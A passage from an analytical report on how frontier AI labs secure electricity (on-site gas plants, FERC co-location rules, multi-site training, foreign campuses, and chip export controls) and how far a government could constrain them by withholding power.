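| Arrangement | Equipment and fuel | Main approvals | Time to power | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated plant | Small turbines, engines or fuel cells; batteries; gas | Air permit, zoning, sometimes state siting approval | 18 to 24 months; a few months with trailer-mounted units | About $100 |
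| On-site plant, grid later | The same, plus a substation | The same, plus a utility study | The same for first power; often years for the grid | About $135 until the grid arrives |
| Co-location | Short power lines and protective equipment; the plant's own fuel | Grid operator's study; state retail rules | Varies with the study and upgrades | About $70, plus any premium the plant's owner charges |
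| Flexible load | Remote controls; batteries or backup generators | Service agreement with the utility or grid operator | A 90-day decision in SPP, then construction | About $70 or less, plus lost computing time |

The estimate for an isolated plant assumes a cost of $3,000 per kilowatt of demand, including spare units and installation. Recovering that over ten years at 10 percent interest adds about $56 per megawatt-hour. Gas at $4 per million British thermal units adds about $36, and maintenance adds perhaps $10. If the campus moved to the grid after five years and the plant was then worthless, the total would be about $135 per megawatt-hour, nearly twice the grid price.

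### How much capacity runs on its own power

Thomas found 59 US data center projects that plan to generate their own power, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW, more than a quarter of all planned US data center capacity. Developers announced 92 percent of the 90 GW in 2025 or later.

Very little of the private generation planned for data centers has been built. By mid-2026 four projects were running about 2 GW of their own generation, and developers were installing another 1.1 GW. About 32 GW had permits, and the remaining 53 GW was only announced or in early planning. Worldwide, BloombergNEF also counted 2 GW of on-site gas power operating, with 114 GW planned, mostly in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

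Thomas expects about 3 GW to be running by the end of 2026. A year later, the total could be as low as 5 GW if many projects are late, or 13 GW if every project with a signed tenant finishes on time. Some projects will probably never open. According to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, Fermi America wants to build up to 17 GW in Texas but could not raise the money without a tenant, so satellite images showed no noticeable construction for months.

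Enverus forecasts that on-site generation will serve 22.5 GW of new data center demand between 2026 and 2030, about 36 percent of all additions. Nearly two-thirds of new capacity would still depend on the grid. But frontier labs are among the most eager users of private power. Thomas reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed leases for more than 10 GW of it. That is about ten times the IT power of New Carlisle.

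### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI started the trend. In June 2024 it began bringing gas generators on trailers to its first Colossus data center in Memphis, and it switched on the first group of chips by early September. By mid-2026 its two Colossus sites had 1,498 MW of gas turbines, three-quarters of all the on-site capacity running at US data centers.

xAI put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2. It had 18 there in the summer of 2025 and 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

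The Clean Air Act requires a permit to build a major source of pollution. Mississippi's environmental agency told xAI it did not need one because its turbines were on trailers and would run for less than 12 months, according to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. The federal Environmental Protection Agency has long required permits for such turbines (Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*).

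In March 2026 the state approved a permit for 41 permanent turbines, a week after an xAI official discussed the project at the White House (Wittenberg, 2026, *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*). The civil rights organization NAACP and two local groups appealed the permit in April, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026). In July the state let 13 of the temporary turbines run past the 12-month limit because supply problems had delayed the permanent ones.

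The NAACP has also sued xAI for running 27 turbines without a permit, asking the court to stop the turbines and fine the company for each day of violation. The site could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, which gives the plaintiffs' side of the case.

The Justice Department, Mississippi's governor and the Pentagon's chief AI officer all supported xAI by asking the court to dismiss the case. In October xAI told an appeals court that the US military relied on its Grok model "for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

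On October 30 a federal judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit, ruling that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). The judge has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. In Memphis, the county's air pollution board dismissed an appeal over the first site as moot in December 2025, according to the online chronology *Primary documents*.

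xAI built its data centers faster than its opponents could get a ruling, but only because state officials allowed it. A state agency that wanted to stop the project could have demanded a permit at the start. The lawsuit also shows that a president does not fully control air permits, since private groups can enforce the Clean Air Act even when the federal government objects.

### Abilene and the larger projects

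Stargate Abilene in Texas, which OpenAI uses, combines on-site gas with the grid. The developer, Crusoe, ordered ten turbines from GE Vernova in December 2024 and had 360 MW of turbines running by January 2026, less than half of the 824 MW of IT capacity that Epoch AI estimates for the campus. Crusoe plans about 1 GW of on-site generation so that OpenAI can start large training runs before the full grid connection is ready.

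Crusoe has also ordered 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft developer that had never sold power equipment. They would supply 1.21 GW for $1.25 billion, with the first deliveries in 2027. Thomas describes several even larger projects:

| Project | Main user | On-site power | Equipment | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Frontier, Texas | OpenAI and Oracle | 2.58 GW | 620 piston engines | Five buildings going up; most power due in 2027 or later |
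| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | OpenAI and Oracle | 2.45 GW | Fuel cells | Likely to miss its 2027 target |
| Monarch, West Virginia | Microsoft | 2 GW in the first phase | Piston engines | Engine deliveries due from September 2026 |
| Joule, Utah | None signed | 4 GW ordered | Piston engines | First buildings due in 2027 |
| Socrates, Ohio | Meta | 400 MW | Small turbines and engines | Under construction |

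Monarch, Joule and Socrates would have no grid connection. Thomas considers Monarch and Joule riskier than most because they depend on thousands of engines working together, which nobody has tried at this scale. By contrast, Vantage Data Centers has run a 132 MW site in Virginia entirely on its own turbines since September 2025, after the local utility said it could not connect the site for many years.

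### FERC's rules for co-location in PJM

A data center co-located with a power plant may draw nothing from the grid on most days but need a gigawatt when the plant breaks down. This raises the question of how much the campus should pay for a grid it rarely uses, which doesn't arise for sites with no grid connection. PJM had no clear rules for co-located sites, and its transmission owners treated similar projects differently.

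In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to write rules for co-located load, meaning a customer that connects on the power plant's side of the point where the plant joins the grid. FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) keeps the existing network service and adds three new ones:

- **Network service:** PJM plans to supply the whole campus at any time. The customer pays for its full demand, even if the neighboring plant meets most of it.
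- **Interim non-firm service:** A customer waiting for network service can use the grid before the upgrades are finished, but PJM can interrupt it. The customer does not pay for power plant capacity during this time.
- **Firm contract demand:** The customer reserves a fixed amount of guaranteed grid power.
- **Non-firm contract demand:** The customer uses the grid only when there is room, and can choose to reserve nothing at all.

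For example, a 1 GW campus beside an 800 MW plant could reserve 200 MW of firm contract demand. If the plant failed, the campus would have to cut its use to 200 MW, unless it had also bought non-firm service and the grid had power to spare. A firm reservation lasts at least a year, and the customer cannot switch back and forth to exploit changes in the capacity market, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026).

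A campus that draws no power from the grid still has to pay for some grid services if its plant stays connected. These include balancing supply and demand from moment to moment and restarting the grid after a blackout. The plant's owner can avoid these charges by disconnecting the plant from PJM's grid and using it to supply the campus alone.

FERC upheld the new services in June 2026, set some of their rates and extended them to customers with their own behind-the-meter generation, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). Commissioner Judy Chang worried that campuses using little grid service would raise other customers' bills. FERC may later consider an extra charge for relying on the grid.

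State law can still block a deal. Developers must comply with state franchise and retail supply rules, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* points out. If a state gives one utility the exclusive right to sell electricity to local customers, a plant's owner may be unable to sell directly to the campus.

A president who wanted to deny the labs the new services would need FERC to reverse a policy that its chairman, Laura Swett, called "a monumental step towards fortifying America’s national and economic security" (FERC (2025)).

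### What a lab would pay for speed

Labs accept expensive and inefficient generators because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI and delay is expensive. In an essay listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Ho, Edelman and colleagues argue that power is less of a bottleneck than many people think.

One test of the argument is a 1 GW campus that pays $140 per megawatt-hour, twice the assumed grid price. As before, 800 MW of the power runs servers, and the computing hardware costs $24 billion and lasts five years. At Epoch AI's typical figures, the building and other equipment cost another $11.2 billion. This estimate spreads that $11.2 billion over 15 years and leaves out staff and financing.

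| Yearly cost | Grid power at $70 | Private power at $140 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Computing hardware | $4.8 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Building and other equipment | $0.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Total | $6.2 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Electricity's share | 10% | 18% |

Doubling the price of electricity therefore adds about $613 million a year, or 10 percent of the total. Thomas estimates that AI data centers earn $10 million to $12 million per megawatt each year. Microsoft's deal with the computing company Nebius, worth $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW, supports that range. At $10 million per megawatt, 800 MW of servers would earn $8 billion a year.

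Suppose the lab already owns the chips, which will be obsolete in five years. On private power, it would earn about $34 billion in that time after paying for electricity. If it waited for the grid, it would earn more each year but start later, and it would earn less overall if the wait exceeded about five months. If revenue were half as high, the break-even wait would be about 11 months. Most waits that lead labs to choose private power are much longer.

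The financial case is weaker if the lab has not bought its chips yet, because it could wait to buy them until the grid was ready. Starting a year earlier would then bring in about $1.2 billion of profit, enough to pay the higher electricity bill for two years. A lab might still pay to avoid falling behind its competitors. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the largest site would grow 2.3-fold during a one-year delay.

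Flexible grid service could be cheaper than either choice. If the grid operator cut off the whole campus for 100 hours a year, the lab would lose about $91 million in revenue, roughly a seventh of the extra cost of private power. But frequent interruptions could easily eliminate that saving.

A government could not stop a lab by making electricity somewhat more expensive. On these figures, the campus would cover the costs in the table until electricity reached about $280 per megawatt-hour. Once the chips and building were paid for, the campus would be worth running at any electricity price below about $900 per megawatt-hour.

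### What the state can still withhold

Air permits are probably the government's strongest tool against on-site gas. Nebius has struggled to get one for a 400 MW plant in Vineland, New Jersey, and seven of the nine batches of computing it promised Microsoft depend on that plant. A lab can reduce the permitting problem by choosing cleaner equipment. Partly because of local opposition, Project Jupiter replaced its planned turbines with fuel cells, which emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxide.

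Fuel cells still need gas, and New Mexico blocked a pipeline that would have supplied the project. States oversee many pipelines within their borders, while FERC reviews new interstate ones. FERC could delay a pipeline a lab needs, but many developers avoid long pipelines by building near gas fields in states such as Texas and Pennsylvania.

Zoning and state siting rules give officials another chance to refuse these projects, but states are competing for them. Ohio created a 45-day approval process, with no public hearing, for on-site power plants. In Wyoming, some developers avoid an 18-month state review by building in existing industrial parks. Five states account for 83 percent of the planned on-site capacity, so a federal government that wanted to block it would have to overcome resistance from the states most eager to host it.

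The federal government has more influence over equipment, through priority orders. A lab can have a permit and still lack equipment, as xAI's delayed turbines show. In an emergency, DOE might also order a lab's plant to supply the grid, but that would work only if the plant was already connected or close enough to the grid to be connected quickly.

Briefly cutting grid power to a campus that also has its own generators would achieve little. PJM (2026) reports that on July 22, 2026, data centers using nearly 3.9 GW switched to their own generators after a routine network disturbance, without being ordered to. PJM now wants rules to keep large computing sites connected during such disturbances.

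An isolated campus is more exposed because it may depend on a single gas pipeline. A president might try to send its gas elsewhere under the Defense Production Act, which the government used to direct gas supplies in California in 2001. The lab would challenge the order in court, but without stored fuel or a second pipeline, the campus would have to shut down while the lab waited for a ruling.

So far, federal policy has encouraged private power plants. With support from the White House, executives at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI agreed to pay for power plants and grid upgrades, according to *AI Data Centers Go Off the Grid*. The administration wanted to calm worries about rising electricity bills, but each plant a lab builds for itself also makes the lab less dependent on the grid.

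## Spreading training across sites and building abroad

A lab with its own power plant can avoid the queue for grid connections, but it still needs land, fuel and permits for a very large campus. It could instead divide the campus among several smaller sites, which would make it easier to avoid a local shortage or a hostile county board. It could also build in a country whose government wants its business. The lab's home government would then have no control over the campus's electricity, though it might still control the chips.

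### How several data centers train one model

An AI model consists of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which training changes in small steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of data and calculate how to adjust every parameter to improve the model's performance. Researchers call this set of adjustments the gradient.

The simplest way to split training across sites is data parallelism. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The sites then exchange gradients, average them and apply the same update to every copy. If the exchange is slow, expensive chips sit idle until it finishes.

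The speed of the exchange depends on the link's bandwidth (the amount of data it carries per second) and its delay (the time a signal takes to arrive). A signal in optical fiber travels 1,000 km in about 5 milliseconds, while a training step can last several seconds, so bandwidth is usually the harder problem.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method that needs far less bandwidth between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends the total change. The sites combine these changes into one update and continue from the same new version. A later variant sends the model in pieces while the chips keep working. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse.

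### Two sites 1,000 km apart

Suppose a lab splits the training of a 2-trillion-parameter model between two campuses 1,000 km apart. At 16 bits per parameter, each site has to send 32 terabits to the other at each step. If a step takes five seconds and the lab will accept a 5 percent slowdown, the exchange has to finish in 0.25 seconds, including about 0.01 seconds for the signal's round trip.

| Method | Data sent by each site | Time available | Bandwidth each way |
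|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 32 terabits | 0.24 seconds | 133 terabits per second |
| Exchange every 24 steps, in the background | 32 terabits | 120 seconds | 267 gigabits per second |
| The same, compressed to 4 bits per parameter | 8 terabits | 120 seconds | 67 gigabits per second |

One pair of fibers can carry about 51 terabits per second, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* The lab would need three pairs to exchange gradients at every step. Burying a new 1,000 km cable would cost about $53 million, roughly 0.1 percent of the typical cost of 1 GW of server capacity.

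With the less frequent exchanges, the lab would need only a small part of one pair. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over 1,000 km of fiber and found that a single wavelength of light could carry 52 billion values per second at 16 bits each, or 158 billion at 5 bits. The 2-trillion-parameter update would then take about 38 seconds at 16 bits or 13 seconds at 5 bits, well within the two minutes available.

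### Epoch AI's 10 GW network

Epoch AI analyzed a much larger case, a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km ring of fiber would connect them. The hypothetical model would have 72 trillion parameters, 36 times as many as in the two-site example.

The sites would exchange gradients at every step, without relying on DiLoCo. Each link would need 6,000 terabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds, including 0.024 seconds of delay around the ring. In the worst case, a 100-day training run would take five days longer.

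The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. This estimate does not account for the difficulty of getting permits for fiber routes across many states and of keeping 23 sites working together.

Electricity is the weaker part of the plan. Many of these gas plants run mainly when demand is high, so they have the least spare capacity at those times. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants would be ready to supply so much power. It also cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the US grid could power 76 GW of new data centers if the centers reduced their use for about 22 hours a year.

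Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses up to about a gigawatt and to split training only when they cannot get enough power in one place. Beyond 10 gigawatts, it expects them to favor networks of sites that each use a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

### What companies have done so far

Google has the longest public record of training models across multiple sites. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Google trained its first Gemini model across multiple data centers, although it is unclear how many there were or how far apart. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* reports that Google DeepMind has also trained models across several campuses.

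Microsoft is building a network to train models across data centers in distant regions, including its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. Transformer reports that Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. In 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

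*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment. In its version of DiLoCo, no site waits for the others. A central program collects updates from the sites that are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and sends back the combined result.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes the training of a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. This was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same kind of link. Douillard and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors their method, because a company planning a large conventional run would install much more bandwidth.

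In simulations, which give a fairer comparison, training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centers while keeping the chips busy 95 percent of the time would require 198 gigabits per second of bandwidth with the conventional method and 0.84 with the new one.

### How much quality a lab loses

Distance itself does little harm if the lab installs enough fiber. The model gets worse mainly when the lab divides the work among many groups of chips and lets each group train alone for longer. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that, for the same amount of computing, DiLoCo produces worse models as the number of groups or the number of steps between exchanges increases.

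Douillard and colleagues found almost no loss in performance with eight groups. Their 9-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0 on text tests, compared with 67.8 for conventional training, and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 56.2. With 16 groups, a smaller model did slightly worse. They expect larger models and longer training to reduce the gap.

Compression has limits too. Douillard and colleagues shrank updates to 4 bits per value with almost no loss in performance, but at 2 bits the model's error rose by 32 percent. Reddy found that a small language model tolerated even 1 bit early in training. That was a single short run, so the longer Google experiment by Douillard and colleagues is a better guide.

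Other researchers have tried to reduce the time sites spend waiting. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies of the model differ slightly after each exchange, which keeps the chips busier but can make training less stable.

No public experiment has established how well these methods work on the largest models. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) uses a simulator to estimate the extra computing that DiLoCo requires. In the simulations, the increase is trivial unless the run has many sites, little memory and slow links, but according to the paper, nobody knows the exact figure at frontier scale. A lab with dedicated fiber and fewer than ten sites could avoid most of this uncertainty by exchanging gradients at every step.

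### Which kinds of training divide most easily

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a program, and training strengthens the approaches that succeed. Each attempt can run at a different site without contact with the others. The site sends back a record of the attempt and a score, which are far smaller than a gradient. A central site updates the model and periodically sends out a new copy.

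Reinforcement learning and the generation of artificial training data are both easy to split across sites. Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a 10 GW cluster to go to these two tasks, and treats pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of data, as the hardest to split. A lab could therefore keep pretraining on its best-connected campuses and run reinforcement learning wherever it can find power.

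### Ten sites of 200 MW

Ten 200 MW sites would use 2 GW in total, compared with the 1.2 GW or more that New Carlisle probably needs. The lab could put them in places that each have some spare capacity, without waiting for any one utility to supply 2 GW. If a county board rejected one site, the lab would lose a tenth of the planned capacity and could look for a replacement.

Cutting off a site that is already running would also do less damage. With Douillard and colleagues' method, the other sites keep training when one drops out and bring it up to date when it returns. Losing one site in ten would slow the run by about a tenth instead of stopping it. Frequent outages could still make the model worse. In Reddy's tests on a tiny model, the final error rose by about 16 percent when each site missed roughly a quarter of its exchanges with the others, in long stretches.

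Splitting the campus reduces the leverage of local and state officials much more than that of the national government. The ten sites would probably fall under several utilities and state commissions, but a president could apply the same emergency order or equipment rule to all ten. The sites would also be too big to go unnoticed. Texas applies its large-load law from 75 MW, and PJM's rejected curtailment plan would have started at 50 MW. The lab would need more than 40 sites to keep each one below 50 MW.

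The lab would also need ten local approvals, ten grid studies and permits for the fiber between the sites. Smaller sites don't always connect much faster. Epoch AI reports that connection requests of 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process.

A public AI project could use the same methods. DOE could link data centers at several of its sites, so the 245 acres at Oak Ridge would not have to hold the whole project. An intergovernmental project could divide a training run among its members, since 1,000 or 2,000 km of fiber would add little delay.

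### Campuses in the Gulf and Norway

OpenAI and its partners in Stargate, its data center venture with Oracle and SoftBank, have made the best-known attempts to build abroad. The largest is in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati AI company G42 leads construction of a planned 5 GW campus. The US and UAE governments announced the campus in May 2025 as part of a technology agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

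The first phase, Stargate UAE, is to provide 1 GW for $30 billion. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that two buildings for the first 200 MW were complete by December 2026. The Emirati newspaper الاتحاد, in *«جي 42» تستكمل مرحلة إنشائية رئيسة في مجمّع الذكاء الاصطناعي الإماراتي الأميركي* (2026), calls this a major construction stage, which does not necessarily mean that the chips are installed and running.

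| Campus or program | Planned capacity | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW | Buildings for 200 MW complete |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | More than 6 GW | Raising money; the company says work is on schedule |
| Narvik, Norway | 230 MW, later 520 MW | 100 MW under construction, due in 2027 |
| Helgeland, Norway | Up to 1 GW | Waiting for a grid connection |

The Saudi figures come from الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Humain belongs to the Saudi state's investment fund and would spread its 6 GW around the country.

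Very little of this capacity is running. The UAE has the most data center capacity in the Gulf, but its operating sites total only 476 MW, according to البيان (2026). That is less than half of New Carlisle's IT power. Most of Stargate's growth will be in the United States, where Epoch AI expects its sites to exceed 9 GW by 2029.

Plans abroad can change quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* promised 100,000 Nvidia chips at Narvik by the end of 2026, with OpenAI as an initial customer. In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent capacity there that the developer, Nscale, had intended for OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI*. Another 30,000 chips for Microsoft are due from 2027 (ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*). OpenAI now plans to rent the capacity through Microsoft (Techzine's *OpenAI scales back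 Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*).

OpenAI also dropped its British Stargate project, and Google took over the London site, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*. American companies still wanted computing capacity in Europe. In August 2026, for example, an unnamed "leading American AI lab" signed a 16-year contract worth 55 billion kroner, more than $5 billion, with a data center at Tydal in Norway (Digi.no's *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026)).

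### The host country has a queue too

A lab that leaves one country's grid queue may end up in another country's. Nscale has asked Norway's state-owned grid company, Statnett, for 1 GW at Helgeland and 140 MW for another data center (Fenstad, 2026, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*). The queue is already full, so Nscale can get the gigawatt only if other applicants drop out (Valle, 2026, *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland*).

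The UAE can move faster because its government controls the land and most of the electricity supply. But the 5 GW campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). In a shortage, the government could have to choose between supplying the campus and supplying its other customers.

The lab would also depend heavily on the host's leaders. If it moved to Abu Dhabi to escape political control over its electricity, it would rely on G42, a company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

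### Chip licenses as the home state's reply

The US government can restrict the chips that a foreign data center needs, even though it cannot tell Norway or the UAE how to allocate electricity. Since October 2023, companies have needed a US license to export the most advanced AI chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan with American technology, so a lab cannot avoid the license requirement by shipping directly from the factory.

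A gigawatt supports about 370,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, by Epoch AI's figures. Using the first 200 MW at the Abu Dhabi campus would therefore take about 74,000 chips, and using the full 5 GW would take about 1.85 million. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 newer Nvidia chips for G42. If each used as much power as a GB200, they would use about 95 MW in total. Without further licenses, the campus would lack the chips to use the rest of its power.

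A lab would also find it harder to overturn the refusal of an export license than a discriminatory grid connection rule. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually rely on to challenge federal agencies.

The US government can also attach conditions to chip exports. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's US data centers, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In a similar deal, the United States could require a foreign campus to reserve some of its computing for a public AI project. Ten percent of a 1 GW campus would give the project 100 MW, more than three times what the El Capitan supercomputer uses.

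Investment rules are currently a weaker tool. US restrictions on outbound investment in AI mainly target China, so they do not stop a lab from paying for a data center in Norway or Abu Dhabi. The US government would have to widen them considerably to prevent this.

Refusing licenses would reduce chipmakers' sales and might lead host countries to turn to Chinese suppliers. It would not affect chips that are already abroad. It would also reverse current US policy, which treats the Abu Dhabi campus as an American success.

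### The war in the Gulf

Foreign campuses can also be in physical danger. The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times.

In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran has attacked.

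The UAE has since begun to revise the plan, and will probably build a network of data centers around the country instead of one campus of 26 square kilometers. Officials are considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, and may put the most sensitive computing inside mountains. The first phase is expected to continue at the original site with extra protection. G42 told Reuters the work was progressing as planned.

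Multi-site training makes this dispersal easier. The UAE is only a few hundred kilometers across, so signals between its data centers would take a few milliseconds at most, and its labs could still train one model across all of them. Several sites would probably cost more than one, since each needs its own security, backup power and cooling.

Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the worldwide growth of AI computing, but could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The war makes the Gulf a less reliable place to build for a lab that faces restrictions at home. Norway is safer, but it has less spare grid capacity in the near term.

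### Could a group of states close this exit?

If the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan ran a joint AI project and agreed to deny the labs new electricity, a lab could still build in the Gulf or another country outside the group. The 5 GW planned for Abu Dhabi is almost five times New Carlisle's IT power, so even one large host country outside the agreement could let a lab keep growing.

The members would also be tempted to break the agreement, because a country that admitted a 1 GW campus while its partners refused would gain tax revenue, influence over AI and tens of billions of dollars in investment. The EU already encourages such investment through its AI gigafactories.

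An agreement on chips would be easier to enforce because fewer countries control the supply. American companies design most advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them. If the three governments acted together, they could limit AI computing in countries that had not joined the project. A joint project without the United States would have much less power over the labs, which could keep building at home.

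## How much power a state would have to withhold

Even if no lab could build abroad, a government that wanted to hold the labs back would have to decide how much electricity to deny them at home. The amount depends on how large a training run a lab needs to stay at the frontier and how much of its power the lab can spare for that run.

### From operations to gigawatts

AI researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations in it. The power it needs is:

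P = C × PUE / (T × e)

C is the number of operations and T is the length of the run in seconds. e is the servers' efficiency in useful operations per joule. A joule is the energy that one watt delivers in one second. PUE, the ratio used in China's data center rules, accounts for cooling and other overhead.

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but in a large training run it often waits for data. Its utilization, the share of that maximum that becomes useful work, is typically around 40 percent. Each H100 accounts for 1,275 watts of server power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so e is about 310 billion useful operations per joule.

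For a run of 10²⁷ operations over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) in a building with a PUE of 1.1, the formula gives:

P = (10²⁷ × 1.1) / (8.64 × 10⁶ × 3.1 × 10¹¹) ≈ 0.41 GW

The run would occupy about 290,000 chips. Nvidia's newer GB200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s and accounts for 1,833 watts, so it performs 1.76 times as many operations per joule as an H100. A lab can roughly double that efficiency again by using 8-bit numbers, though their lower precision makes training harder.

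| Operations in 100 days | H100, 16-bit | GB200, 16-bit | GB200, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 41 MW | 23 MW | 12 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 410 MW | 233 MW | 116 MW |
| 10²⁹ | 41 GW | 23 GW | 12 GW |

### Forecasts and actual runs

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025) forecast that a single training run would need a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. Because several US companies would be competing at that scale, it estimated that frontier training would need 20 to 25 GW by 2028, and all US AI at least 50 GW. A 5 GW site full of GB200s could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days.

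Anthropic's recent models have been far smaller than that. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. On GB200s, such a run would need at most 23 MW for 100 days. He added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

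The forecast could still prove right, because it concerns 2027 and 2028, and "most" leaves room for larger models. In a forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that Anthropic's next, bigger model would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. The bigger model would need about 350 MW on GB200s, less than a fifth of the 2 GW that Anthropic expected for 2027. Anthropic made its forecast in a paper urging the government to speed up permits and grid connections, so it had a reason to emphasize how much power it might need.

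### Epoch AI's "AI Manhattan Project"

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a study for Epoch AI, estimated that a US government project could have the equivalent of 27 million H100s and complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. The estimate assumes that the government would spend as large a share of national income as it did on the Apollo program, about $244 billion a year, and take over most of the private sector's AI chips.

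Berg and Ho estimate that 7.4 GW of power would be needed, which is probably much too low. They multiplied the servers' power by the 40 percent utilization factor, but utilization measures how much useful arithmetic a chip does, not how much electricity it uses. A chip waiting for data still draws power, and a server usually draws most of its rated power during a large training run. The factor belongs in the count of operations, where they also used it.

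Without the factor, the project would need 18.5 GW. The formula gives a similar answer. By that method, 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need 41 GW on H100s using 8-bit numbers, or about 20 GW on the more efficient chips that Berg and Ho expected. If the servers averaged three-quarters of their rated power, the project would still use about 14 GW.

The correction weakens their conclusion that power would not hold the project back. They noted that developers already planned to add 8.8 GW of gas plants in 2027. That would cover 7.4 GW but less than half of 18.5 GW. They also assumed that the Defense Production Act would let the government requisition power from nearby plants, which the law no longer allows.

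The project Berg and Ho describe would take over the labs' chips instead of competing with the labs. They estimate that pooling the chips would give the largest project four to five times as much computing, even if power plants were built no faster. A government that did this would not need to withhold electricity from the labs, but it would need legal authority or the companies' consent to take the chips.

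### How much power the labs have

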